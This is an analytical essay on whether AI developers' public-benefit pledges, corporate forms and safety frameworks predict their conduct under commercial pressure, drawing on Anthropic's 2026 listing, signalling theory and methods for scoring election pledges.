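# Do public-benefit commitments predict how AI developers behave under commercial pressure?

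## What have AI developers promised, and what pulls against the promises?

In charters, company statutes and public pledges, several of the companies that build the most capable AI systems have declared that they exist to benefit humanity and not only to earn money for their owners. Keeping such commitments can become expensive, so outsiders have to decide how much weight to give them. For example, Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude chatbot, began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. That day, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, taking as long as it needed to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he added, in the version that Hindustan Times printed.

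A reader can't infer much from Amodei's words alone. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), Anthropic had just raised $81.3 billion from the share sale and another $26 billion privately. An executive would probably have given much the same speech whether or not he meant to hold out against his new shareholders. The promise also makes Anthropic the judge of its own confidence, so it is hard to say what would show that the company had broken it. The prospectus, the document in which a company must describe itself to investors before selling them shares, is more guarded. After a close reading, the blogger thezvi concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. Still, Amodei made the promise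 in public, with investors listening, and critics can quote it back to him.

### Kinds of commitment

A mission commitment is a public statement that an organisation will serve a purpose other than its owners' profit, whether or not the law requires it to. A specific commitment is a promise to take a named action or keep to a named limit, so an outsider could tell whether the organisation kept it. AI developers have made both kinds, in documents that range roughly from loose to tight.

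The mission statement is the loosest kind of promise, because it states a purpose with no procedure behind it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, by which it means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Google's old motto, "Don't Be Evil," was a similar promise. Ortutay (2026) recalls in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that Google featured the motto prominently in its 2004 prospectus and that it had no legal force.

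OpenAI's charter sets out principles of conduct. In it, the company promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that shares its values, and to start assisting that project, if the race to build artificial general intelligence reaches a late stage.

A company's purpose clause states its aim in its certificate of incorporation, the document it files with a state to become a legal entity. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, collected several developers' purpose clauses in July 2025. Anthropic's purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Elon Musk's xAI registered in Nevada with the purpose of advancing scientific discovery and deepening understanding of the universe, which is a kind of public benefit but doesn't mention safety.

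Safety frameworks are much more concrete. They are policies in which developers publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. 吕 (2026) described the test in *Anthropic更新招股书*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. AI must speed up progress so much that one year brings as much as two years did at the 2018 to 2024 pace. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it might soon reach that threshold, but that it had not yet found that any existing model had.

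Developers have also made promises to governments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, pledged to the White House to have their systems tested for security risks before release, partly by outside experts. The pledge was voluntary and carried no penalty. An agreement with a public authority is more binding, since the authority usually has some legal power to bargain with. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, it reached agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Among other conditions, it accepted that its directors would consider the mission, and not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security.

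The order is only rough, because a more precise promise is not necessarily more binding. Anthropic's purpose clause has legal force, but it is so broad that its directors could defend almost any business decision under it. The Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold that people can debate using data, but Anthropic can rewrite the policy. To be useful for forecasting conduct, a promise would need to be both precise and hard to revoke, and developers have made few promises like that.

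### What a public benefit corporation is

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both public benefit corporations (PBCs). A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects.

A PBC has shareholders, can pay them dividends, and pays tax like any other corporation, as DT Next's *Corporate experiment* points out. A nonprofit, by contrast, has no shareholders, must spend any surplus on its purpose, and often pays no tax on that surplus.

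Unlike directors of an ordinary company, directors of a PBC may weigh the public's interest as well as shareholders' when money and purpose conflict. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrated the difference to Ortutay with Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk had offered far more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth, so its directors would have breached their duties to shareholders by turning him down, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

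But the law does not specify how much weight directors must give each interest. The PBC form protects directors who want to give up profit for the mission, but it also lets directors favor shareholders every time and still claim they struck a balance. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic's arrangements leave it wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. States differ on who can sue a PBC over its purpose. There is also little track record, because few PBCs are publicly listed. They include the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software maker Veeva Systems. DT Next put Anthropic's expected value at 30 times that of Veeva, the next largest.

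### Where the commercial pressure comes from

Commercial pressure here means any situation where keeping a commitment would make a developer lose revenue, investment, customers, staff or competitive position. Nearly all the good figures concern Anthropic, which published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it a week later. OpenAI has filed only confidentially and has postponed its listing to 2027, so less is public about the pressure on it. 吕 relayed market reports that OpenAI had cut the target of its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, which would suggest that investors were becoming harder to please.

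The first pressure is the need for capital, because a developer pays to train a model long before the model earns anything. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, gave that up-front cost as a reason companies like hers go public, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market*. Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Less than a third of that went on serving customers, by the calculation in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, and most of the rest went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude.

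Developers also book computing capacity years ahead. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, $70 billion of it within twelve months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate, slightly less than it has committed to spend over the next twelve months. The $895.4 billion total overstates the burden, because about $214 billion of it is in arrangements that carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as a partner finding finance, as 吕 noted, and roughly half of the total falls due after 2030. But much of the remainder is firm. Anthropic must pay for contracts worth $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity, according to thezvi.

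Anthropic's customers have made no comparable promise. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that roughly 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and that much of Anthropic's revenue rests on contracts that let customers cut back or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had only about $10.8 billion of business under contract and still to deliver. Anthropic told investors that, to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly."

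If Anthropic held back a risky model, it would still pay rent on its chips during the delay. But it could presumably use idle training chips for paying work, since it treats its computing capacity as one pool and says that customers want more of it than it has. By thezvi's account, it also had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, before the listing brought in more. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, its third-quarter operating loss was $567 million, which is small beside those reserves. (The net loss of $104 billion over nine months is mostly an accounting charge that grew because the company's valuation rose.) On these numbers, Anthropic could probably afford a pause of a few months. A long pause would be harder to afford, because by then a competitor may have the better model.

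Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second and by 47% from the second to the third. thezvi attributes the slowdown partly to a period when customers disliked some of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is one observer's reading, he also mentions seasonal effects, and 47% growth in three months is still fast. But customers who can leave without notice can respond to a rival's release within weeks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the rivalry to a New York Times conference as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing, NPR reported. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay she also worries that American companies may start to rethink their own restrictions because Chinese developers give away models that will answer nearly anything.

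Large customers also have some leverage, but it is limited. Sacra, a firm that researches companies for investors, puts Anthropic's five largest customers at about 25% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026, with none above 10%, so the company could survive losing any one of them. Governments can do more to a supplier than stop buying. After Anthropic refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, the US government designated it a supply chain risk. This is presumably part of what Amodei meant by political pressure.

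Some of Anthropic's investors are also its suppliers and rivals. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. Both hold non-voting shares, so any influence they have comes less from shareholder meetings than from chip contracts. The private sale in November added to this group. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* names Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC among the buyers, alongside Google.

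Finally, the stock market listing itself puts pressure on Anthropic's promises, though the company has taken steps to limit this. Reuters' *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the votes on many matters, so ordinary shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company also has a role in choosing directors. But shareholders can still sell, and the price will fall in public. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if Anthropic made decisions for safety's sake that hurt its profits, the share price would react and investors would have reason to press the company. Staff would notice a fall too, because they hold so much equity. NPR estimated that Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold $232 billion, an average of more than $40 million each.

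Amodei replies that money makes the promise easier to keep, since a company in a stronger financial position can better afford to wait. The cash figures give his argument some support, as does DT Next's report that some Anthropic employees want the company to train new models more slowly. The argument is weaker over several years, when the largest contracts fall due and the company must have grown enough to pay for them.

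### Three questions about a promise

People who argue about whether a developer means its promises tend to confuse three questions: whether the developer kept the promise, whether the promise caused the developer's conduct, and whether knowing about the promise helps predict that conduct better than knowing only that the organisation is an AI developer.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and web browsers. The decision was consistent with the company's promise of caution, but it is harder to tell why the company made it. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trust had helped Anthropic to delay, and added that at the time "they felt they were leading the pack". A company that believes it is ahead gives up less by waiting. Anthropic's mission may have produced the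 restraint, its lead may have done so, or the mission may have been enough only because of the lead.

The third question requires comparing developers that have made a mission commitment with developers that haven't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight in ten developers with a commitment hold back a model when they find a serious danger in testing. If eight in ten developers without one do the same, knowing about the commitment doesn't improve the forecast, even though most of those who made it kept it. If only two in ten of the others do so, it improves the forecast a great deal, even if the commitment itself changed nobody's mind, because cautious founders may simply be the ones who write cautious charters. A pledge that every developer signs and obeys may change how all of them behave, but it can't help distinguish between them.

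Any comparison of AI developers with and without a public-benefit purpose rests on very few cases. Of the seven companies the Future of Life Institute covered in July 2025, it listed four (Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI) as ordinary for-profit businesses or parts of one, and three (Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI) as having some form of public-benefit purpose. With so few companies, a change in one company's behavior could reverse the result.

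## Why would a stated mission tell us anything about later conduct?

Because there are so few developers to compare, it helps to ask first why a promise would predict later conduct. There are two possible reasons. One is selection, meaning that people who already care about the public are more likely to make the promise. The other is constraint, meaning that making the promise gives the developer a reason to keep it, because breaking it would now do the developer more harm.

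A forecast based on selection becomes unreliable once the founders leave or lose control, because the promise was evidence only about them. A constraint can remain in force after that, provided that nobody removes it.

### What talk alone can reveal

Economists use "cheap talk" for a message that costs nothing to send and that nobody can enforce. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, the receiver acts on it, and the action affects them both. When their interests differ somewhat, the sender stays deliberately vague. He divides the possible facts into ranges and reveals only which range the truth falls in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in part of the proof, but the theorem stands.)

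Vague messages can remain believable when precise ones can't. Suppose each developer privately knows how devoted it is to the public interest, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely. The public wants its trust in each developer to match that number, but each developer wants to be trusted 10 points more. If the public believed exact numbers, every developer would add 10 to its own, and the public would soon stop believing them.

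But suppose developers can only call themselves "devoted" or "not especially devoted". Those above 30 will choose "devoted", so the public will trust them at 65, the average for that range, and the rest at 15. A developer at 30 would like to be trusted at 40, halfway between 15 and 65, so it gains nothing by switching. If developers want 20 extra points, the dividing line drops to 10. If they want 25, it drops to zero, so they all call themselves devoted and the public learns nothing. This fits Crawford and Sobel's general result that messages can carry more information when the two sides want similar things.

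The example rests on an assumption favorable to developers, that a barely devoted one wants only modest trust. A founder mainly after money or power would presumably take all the trust he could get. If every founder wants the maximum, they will all send whichever message earns it, and we can't infer how devoted any of them is from what they say alone.

What a founder tells recruits may also be more informative than what he tells regulators, because a founder who plans to cut corners has some reason not to fill his company with people who will revolt when he does.

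Critics can quote a public mission statement back to the developer, and staff can resign over it, so it isn't pure cheap talk. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, added a second kind of message to the cheap-talk model, with a penalty for falsifying it. As that penalty shrinks, the results come arbitrarily close to those for pure cheap talk. So if a developer risks only a little embarrassment by breaking its stated mission, the statement probably isn't good evidence of how it will behave.

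### What a costly act can reveal

A costly signal is a statement or act that an insincere party would have to give up a lot to copy. The standard account, Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), is about employers who can't tell good applicants from bad ones before hiring them.

In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to an employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and it teaches them nothing useful. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would end up with 0.5 if he got the education and 1 if he didn't, so he doesn't get it. A more productive worker would end up with 1.25 if she got it, so she does. The employer then finds that educated workers are worth more, even though education didn't make them so.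 The same thing happens for any threshold between 1 and 2. Below 1, everybody gets the education, and above 2, nobody does.

A stated mission can distinguish sincere founders from insincere ones only if committing to it is less of a burden for the sincere. If registering as a public benefit corporation costs every founder the same legal fees and has no later consequences, registration can't distinguish them, however high the fees are. Giving outside trustees the power to replace directors can, because it constrains founders much more if they expect to do things the trustees would oppose.

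Spence also noted that a characteristic can be a signal for some jobs and not for others. Similarly, a founder who caps his own earnings has shown that he cares less about money than most people do, but not that he cares less about power or about being first.

Spence's job applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. AI developers are few, prominent and closely watched, so reputation could make even statements that take little effort to make somewhat more reliable. However, an employer can hire many workers and correct mistaken beliefs about what a degree means. The public has seen only a handful of AI developers tested, so its beliefs about what a mission means could stay wrong for a long time.

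### Putting numbers on the difference

Under Bayes' rule, how far a piece of evidence should move a belief depends on how much more often the evidence turns up when the belief is true than when it is false. All the inputs here are invented.

Suppose 30 of 100 founders are sincere about serving the public. If 90% of the sincere founders state a public mission, and 60% of the insincere ones do too because it helps with recruiting, then 27 sincere and 42 insincere founders state one. A founder who states a mission has a 27 in 69 chance of being sincere, or 39%, up from 30% before the statement. Now suppose 80% of the sincere founders accept a costly restriction, but only 10% of the insincere ones do. That makes 24 sincere founders and 7 insincere ones, so a founder who accepts the restriction has a 24 in 31 chance of being sincere, or 77%.

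| What the founder does | Sincere founders who do it (of 30) | Insincere founders who do it (of 70) | Chance of sincerity if done | Chance of sincerity if not done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a mission | 27 | 42 | 39% | 10% |
| Accepts a costly restriction | 24 | 7 | 77% | 9% |

When nearly all sincere founders state a mission, a founder who doesn't is probably not sincere, so not stating a mission is stronger evidence about a founder's sincerity than stating one.

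The 77% depends heavily on the assumption that only 10% of insincere founders accept the restriction. If investors and recruits begin to reward companies for having such restrictions, more insincere founders will accept them. If that share rose to 40%, the chance that a founder who accepts the restriction is sincere would fall to 46%. The restriction could therefore become poor evidence of sincerity once it is fashionable.

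Sincerity also does not fully determine conduct. Suppose that 80% of sincere founders and 30% of insincere ones would hold back a dangerous model under commercial pressure. Someone who knew nothing about a founder should estimate a 45% chance of holding back. The mission statement raises that estimate to 50%, and the costly restriction raises it to 69%. The 69% figure assumes that the restriction reveals the founder's character but does not affect later choices.

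### Why a sincere promise may not last

Even a sincere promise can fail if the plan behind it is what economists call time-inconsistent, meaning that it is the best plan today but will no longer be the best choice when the time comes to carry it out. Kydland and Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) how this can happen to a government whose goals never change.

"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain. The best outcome is for nobody to build houses there, but once houses are there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People foresee this, so they build. Even if the government announces that it will never pay for flood protection, they have no reason to believe it. A law against building on the plain would solve the problem.

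The trouble arises because people act on what they expect the government to do later. In *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explained the problem using an example with two periods. In the first, the government announces what it will do in the second, hoping to influence people's decisions. By the second, people have already made those decisions, so the government no longer has that reason to do what it announced. The Academy partly credited this insight for the central bank reforms of the 1990s, which were meant to make promises about inflation believable.

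An AI developer can be in a similar position. Its founders promise caution, and because of that promise researchers accept lower pay and donors give money. By then the developer has received much of the promise's benefit, and keeping it may mostly be a disadvantage. Recruits who expect this will trust the promise less from the start. So sincere founders have a selfish reason to want a commitment device, an arrangement that makes the promise harder to break or penalizes breaking it. The comparison isn't exact, because a developer needs new staff and new money every year, which gives it a continuing reason to look trustworthy.

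There is also a plainer way for a promise to fail, which doesn't depend on anyone's expectations: the temptation can grow. A simple rule captures it. A developer keeps a promise when

V + C > G

where V is the value it places on the mission in the case at hand, C is what breaking the promise would cost it, and G is what it would gain by breaking it. This is bookkeeping and not a result from Kydland and Prescott, but it is useful for seeing what a forecast needs.

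Suppose a developer would willingly give up $3 billion to keep a risky model off the market, and breaking its promise would cost it another $2 billion in lost staff and lawsuits. It will hold the model back unless releasing it early would gain more than $5 billion. If the gain is $1 billion in the first year, $4 billion in the third and $8 billion in the fifth, the developer waits until the fifth year and then releases the model. It does so because the gain has grown, not because anyone at the company has changed their mind or because the founders were lying all along.

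A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. After the third year, an observer can infer that V and C together exceed $4 billion, because the developer has resisted a temptation of that size. The record doesn't show whether they exceed $8 billion. The developer would have kept its promise in the fifth year only if someone had added more than $3 billion to the cost of breaking it.

V and C can also change. If more capable systems do more damage when they go wrong, a sincere developer should be willing to give up more to avoid a mistake, so V might rise as fast as G. C could fall if the employees most likely to resign in protest have already left. Nobody can observe V directly, and inferring it afterwards from what the company did would make the rule impossible to refute. The rule works better for comparing how the same developer acts under small and large temptations.

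The rule also treats a company as one person with one set of values. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales coined the term *amoral drift* for the way a public company can abandon its social commitments even when its shareholders share them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains how this happens. A bidder offers a high price for the shares, planning to raise profits by making the company "dirty". Each small shareholder would rather the company stayed clean, but knows that one vote will hardly affect the outcome, feels little responsibility, and sells. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate such a bid and make the company dirty themselves.

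The chapter argues that in AI the greater danger comes from employees and suppliers with large stakes in the company's future profits ("superstakeholders"). A developer may be relying on its staff to impose consequences for a broken promise while also paying them a share of the gain from breaking it.

### Why a founder might choose to be a nonprofit

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs*, explained why even an entirely selfish founder might start a nonprofit, which can't pay its profits out to the people who control it. They largely followed the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who had argued in 1980 that nonprofits arise from "contract failure". Sometimes a buyer can't write an enforceable contract for what he wants, such as kind treatment for an elderly parent, so he may prefer a seller who has less to gain from cheating him.

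In their model, the founder first chooses a legal form, then collects the customer's money, and only then decides how good a product to deliver, and no court can verify its quality. Suppose cutting a corner would save $100 but harm the founder's conscience and reputation by the equivalent of $70. The owner of an ordinary company keeps the $100, so he cuts the corner. The head of a nonprofit can enjoy the money only as perquisites, such as a nicer office or longer holidays. If a dollar of perquisites is worth 60 cents to her, she would gain $60 and lose $70, so she doesn't cut the corner, even if she is just as selfish as he is.

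The ordinary owner chooses the quality q at which c′(q) = b, where c′(q) is the cost of slightly more quality and b is the non-cash penalty for delivering slightly less. The head of a nonprofit chooses the q at which d × c′(q) = b, where d is the value to her of a dollar's worth of perquisites. Because d is less than 1 and each increase in quality costs more than the last, she delivers higher quality than the owner does. Customers expect this and pay more, and employees and donors also have less to fear from her. A founder should choose the nonprofit form when these advantages outweigh the loss from taking profits as perquisites instead of cash.

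This is a theory of constraint, but it also involves selection. Under a technical assumption, founders with a larger b, which can represent altruism, are more likely to choose the nonprofit form. Customers who can't observe altruism could then treat the form as a signal of it. Glaeser and Shleifer mentioned this version but didn't model it.

In their theory, the commitment has value only if the founder can't later convert the business to an ordinary company and keep the profits. They thought American law made it "a pretty credible commitment" because conversions, which did occur among hospitals, came with restrictions on how the profits could be used. They also found that the nonprofit form becomes less attractive to founders as profits rise, because perquisites are worth less to them than cash. In their model, the founder chooses once, at the start. But an AI developer may choose its form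 before it has a product and later face trillion-dollar valuations, which would give its founders a strong reason to want a different form. OpenAI, for example, began as a nonprofit funded by donations.

The theory fits AI less well in another respect. In the theory, a nonprofit protects its customers, employees and donors, who reward it with higher prices, hard work and gifts. Many of the people a dangerous AI system might harm have no dealings with the developer, so they can't reward it for being careful. The nonprofit form can protect them only indirectly, through donors and employees who care what happens to them.

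*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), in the American Business Law Journal, concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than for-profits. It argues that it is a mistake to compare what nonprofit and for-profit managers would each personally gain from cheating. Glaeser, in *The Governance of Not-for-Profit Firms*, points out that a nonprofit faces no takeover threat, has no powerful shareholders, and has a board that rarely answers to anyone outside. He expects many nonprofits to end up resembling workers' cooperatives. Removing shareholders therefore weakens one motive for abandoning the mission, but it doesn't put anyone in charge of enforcing it.

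### When a mission is a reason to take risks

A sincere founder may not always be a better bet than an insincere one. If a developer believes that advanced AI is coming anyway and that its rivals are careless, it can conclude that winning is the most responsible thing it can do. Its mission then gives it a reason to accept dangers it would otherwise avoid.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer puts the chance of disaster at 10% if it reaches a powerful system first and 20% if a rival does. If it releases its next model now, it has a 60% chance of winning, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 10% plus 0.4 × 20%, or 14%. If it waits and does more testing, the risk if it wins falls to 8%, but its chance of winning falls to 40%. The overall risk is then 0.4 × 8% plus 0.6 × 20%, or 15.2%, so a developer that cares only about humanity should release now.

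The calculation favors releasing now only because the developer thinks its rival is less careful. If it thought the rival was as careful as itself, at 10%, releasing now would carry a 10% risk and waiting a 9.2% risk, so it should wait. But people usually overrate their own carefulness, and here doing so is also profitable. Two equally careful developers could each believe that the other was twice as dangerous. Both would then rush, creating a 10% risk, when the risk would have been 8% if both had waited.

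The argument for winning isn't always an excuse, though. Some developers may be more reckless than others, and a careful one that dropped out of the race would lose any influence over how it ends. OpenAI's charter offers one answer by promising to help a safety-conscious rival late in the race, but OpenAI still has to decide that a rival is safety-conscious.

For forecasting, this means that sincerity and caution have to be estimated separately. In the rule for keeping promises, the value a developer places on winning for humanity's sake, W, belongs on the same side as the commercial gain:

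V + C > G + W

A more devoted founder may have both a larger V and a larger W, and it's hard to predict which will increase more. If sincere founders who feel they must win hold back dangerous models only 30% of the time, the same as insincere founders in the earlier example, then knowing for certain whether a founder is sincere would not improve the forecast. The wording of a promise gives some clue. A developer that promises to pause whatever its rivals do has ruled out winning as an excuse for continuing, unlike one that promises to pause only if they do.

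## How is a commitment judged to have been kept or broken?

The wording of a promise also determines whether anyone can check it afterwards. Political scientists have been checking election promises since at least the 1960s by comparing parties' manifestos with what those parties did in government. This is easier than scoring a company, because governments publish their laws and budgets and face voters at regular intervals. But the procedure shows the decisions a scorer has to make before reporting what percentage of its promises a developer kept.

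### How political scientists score a manifesto

The scorer first picks out every statement in a party's manifesto that commits the party to something, then discards the ones that nobody could test. *The Fulfillment of Parties’ Election Pledges* counts a statement as a pledge only if it promises "one specific action or outcome" and people can clearly tell afterwards whether the party delivered it. The wording can be as soft as "we favor" if the party unequivocally backs something testable, but "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" counts only as rhetoric. The published version of the study (Royed, Thomson and colleagues, 2017) covered more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries.

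Next, the scorer needs a deadline. In *Promises made, promises kept?*, Schneider and Thomson (2026) give a party until the end of the government that took office after the election, since the next campaign brings new promises. The scorer then gathers evidence, such as laws, ministerial decrees and budget figures, and codes each pledge as fully, partly or not fulfilled. If a party promised to cut a tax from 25% to 20% but cut it only to 23%, the pledge is partly fulfilled. In their main analysis, Thomson and colleagues grouped full and partial fulfilment together, because the researchers on Italy and Spain hadn't separated them.

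Finally, other people repeat the work to see how much the results depend on who did it. Nine researchers independently marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto. Together they found 99, and pairs of researchers agreed on 74% of these on average. Agreement was higher in tests within single countries, ranging from 80% in Ireland to 94% in Sweden. In a separate test, seven researchers each judged whether the same 40 pledges, five from each of eight countries, had been kept. Pairs agreed 93% of the time on average.

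Chance alone would not produce 93% agreement. If two coders assigned verdicts at random, choosing "fully" half the time, "partly" 20% of the time and "not" 30% of the time, they would agree on 38% of pledges (0.5² + 0.2² + 0.3²). However, the seven researchers all worked from the same evidence, which the specialist on each country had collected and, where necessary, translated. We can therefore conclude that people who see the same evidence usually reach the same verdict, but not that they would have found the same evidence on their own. With a secretive company, finding the evidence is probably harder than judging it.

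### Why company promises are harder to score

Much of what AI developers say would be excluded at the start because it can't be tested. OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity, for example, is untestable in the same way as respect for families. A scorer could make it testable by supplying her own standard of benefit, but she would then be grading OpenAI against her own idea of what it should have promised. Schneider and Thomson's definition doesn't allow this, because the criteria have to come from whoever wrote the promise.

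If the scoring leaves out a company's mission, the company can score high on its remaining commitments despite severe mission drift. For example, it could go on publishing every report it promised while reorganising itself entirely around profit.

Sometimes a promise names an action but lets the company decide when it applies. With Amodei's promise to wait until Anthropic is confident, outsiders can see how long the company waits, but not how confident it is. Many promises also lack a date. A company that says it will publish its test results "in due course" can never be late. The scorer can set a deadline of, say, two years, but she should choose it before checking what the company did, or she can pick the date that gives the answer she wants.

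Much of the relevant conduct takes place inside the company, so often the only evidence about a safety test is the developer's own account. A developer has more reason to tell the public about tests it ran than about tests it skipped, so a scorer who leaves out whatever she can't see will probably be too generous. Some secrecy is innocent, however, because a detailed report on how a model helped with a weapon could itself be dangerous.

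Conditional promises raise a different problem, because they can't be scored until their conditions are met. OpenAI promises in its charter to assist a rival late in the race if certain conditions hold, and OpenAI decides whether they do. If thezvi is right that Anthropic would slow down only along with the rest of the industry, a scorer would have to determine whether the industry had slowed before judging Anthropic.

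Promises not to do something are also easy to overrate. Thomson and colleagues kept pledges to leave things as they are out of their main analysis, because governing parties at least partly fulfilled about nine in ten of them. Many safety promises are of this kind. A developer that promises never to release a model with some dangerous ability, and never builds one, has kept its promise without giving anything up. Counting that as a success would overstate the evidence that the developer is reliable under pressure.

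### Ten commitments and three scores

Suppose a developer publishes ten specific commitments, and a scorer checks them two years later.

- It has fully kept four. It published a safety framework, issued a report with each new model, offered rewards to people who find flaws, and gave staff a confidential line to the board.
- It has partly kept two. Outsiders tested three of its five new models, when it had promised that they would test them all. It spent 6% of its computing on safety research, when it had promised 10%.
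- It has broken two. It released a model without giving evaluators the 30 days it had promised them, and it never published a yearly audit.
- It withdrew one, a promise not to train models above a certain level of ability until its security was better. It did so a few months before it trained such a model.
- Nobody outside can check the last one, a promise to keep customers' private conversations out of its training data.

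| How the scorer counts | Commitments kept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Partial fulfilment counts; the withdrawn and the unobservable commitment drop out | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Partial fulfilment counts; withdrawal is a breach; the unobservable commitment drops out | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| Only full fulfilment counts, over all ten | 4 of 10 | 40% |

Someone who reports 75% assumes that a developer may withdraw a commitment without penalty before it falls due, and that the hidden commitment would have turned out much like the visible ones. Someone who reports 67% does not accept such withdrawals but still gives the developer the benefit of the doubt about what can't be seen. Someone who reports 40% gives no credit for partial compliance and expects the developer to prove that it complied.

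If the scorer accepts partial fulfilment but is unsure how to count the withdrawn commitment and the unobservable one, she can give a range. A range is harder to quote than a single number, but it shows the uncertainty. Counting both commitments against the developer gives 6 of 10, and counting both in its favor gives 8 of 10, so the score is between 60% and 80%.

All of these scores give the ten commitments equal weight, which matters more than which score is used. The four that the developer fully kept required little sacrifice. The three that required the most were probably the share of computing for safety research, the 30 days for evaluators and the delay for better security. The developer partly kept one of these, broke one and withdrew one. So it scores 75% overall without having fully kept any commitment that required much sacrifice. Anyone forecasting conduct under commercial pressure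 should give those three much more weight than the rewards for finding flaws, although three cases are far too few for a reliable percentage. The scorer should decide which commitments require the most sacrifice before she knows whether they were kept.

Scoring a developer by the share of its promises it kept favors developers that promise little. A developer that made two easy promises and kept both would get 100%, and one that published only a mission statement would have no score. Comparing developers on a shared list of promises is fairer, as researchers have done with the pledges that several developers made to the White House in 2023.

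### Why the public sees more broken promises

Political scientists count around 60% of governing parties' pledges as at least partly fulfilled. But Mueller's doctoral thesis on campaign promises cites a survey of 19 countries in which, on average, only 22% of people agreed that the politicians they elect try to keep their promises. Naurin reports in *Democratic representation through the eyes of parliamentarians* that 66% of people in Sweden in 2010 agreed that "one can never trust any of the political parties to keep their promises". She calls this disagreement between scholars and citizens the "pledge puzzle".

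These figures don't measure quite the same thing. Someone could believe that politicians don't try very hard and still accept that they carried out 60% of what they wrote down. In *Citizens’ evaluations of the fulfillment of election pledges*, Thomson (2011) made a fairer comparison, using an Irish panel survey that asked people about specific pledges and comparing their answers with political scientists' verdicts. People's answers depended most on what the government had done. But their party loyalties, information, trust in parties and personal experience often made their verdicts more negative than the government's record justified.

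Thomson and Brandenburg (2018), in *Are citizens good judges of government performance?*, used an experiment in the British Election Study to test how trust affects people's judgments of whether pledges were kept. They asked about six pledges by the parties that formed the 2010 coalition, including the Liberal Democrats' broken pledge on tuition fees and both parties' fulfilled pledge to scrap identity cards. Half the sample read about "promises" made by the parties that later formed the government, and the other half about "policy proposals made in 2010". People were significantly more likely to call a pledge kept if the government had kept it. But when the question mentioned promises and parties, people with little trust in parties became less likely to recognise that a fulfilled pledge had been kept. The wording made no difference for people with high trust.

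People's overall accuracy is less clear. Pétry, Thomson and colleagues compared public verdicts on 36 pledges in six countries with what governments had done, and found that the two matched 62% of the time. Mueller pooled five studies of 29 promises and found that 57% of respondents were wrong or didn't know, so only 43% were right. The two results would be consistent if Pétry and colleagues counted only people who gave a verdict, though the difference may also come from the mix of pledges. Either way, public opinion is too unreliable to replace checking the record.

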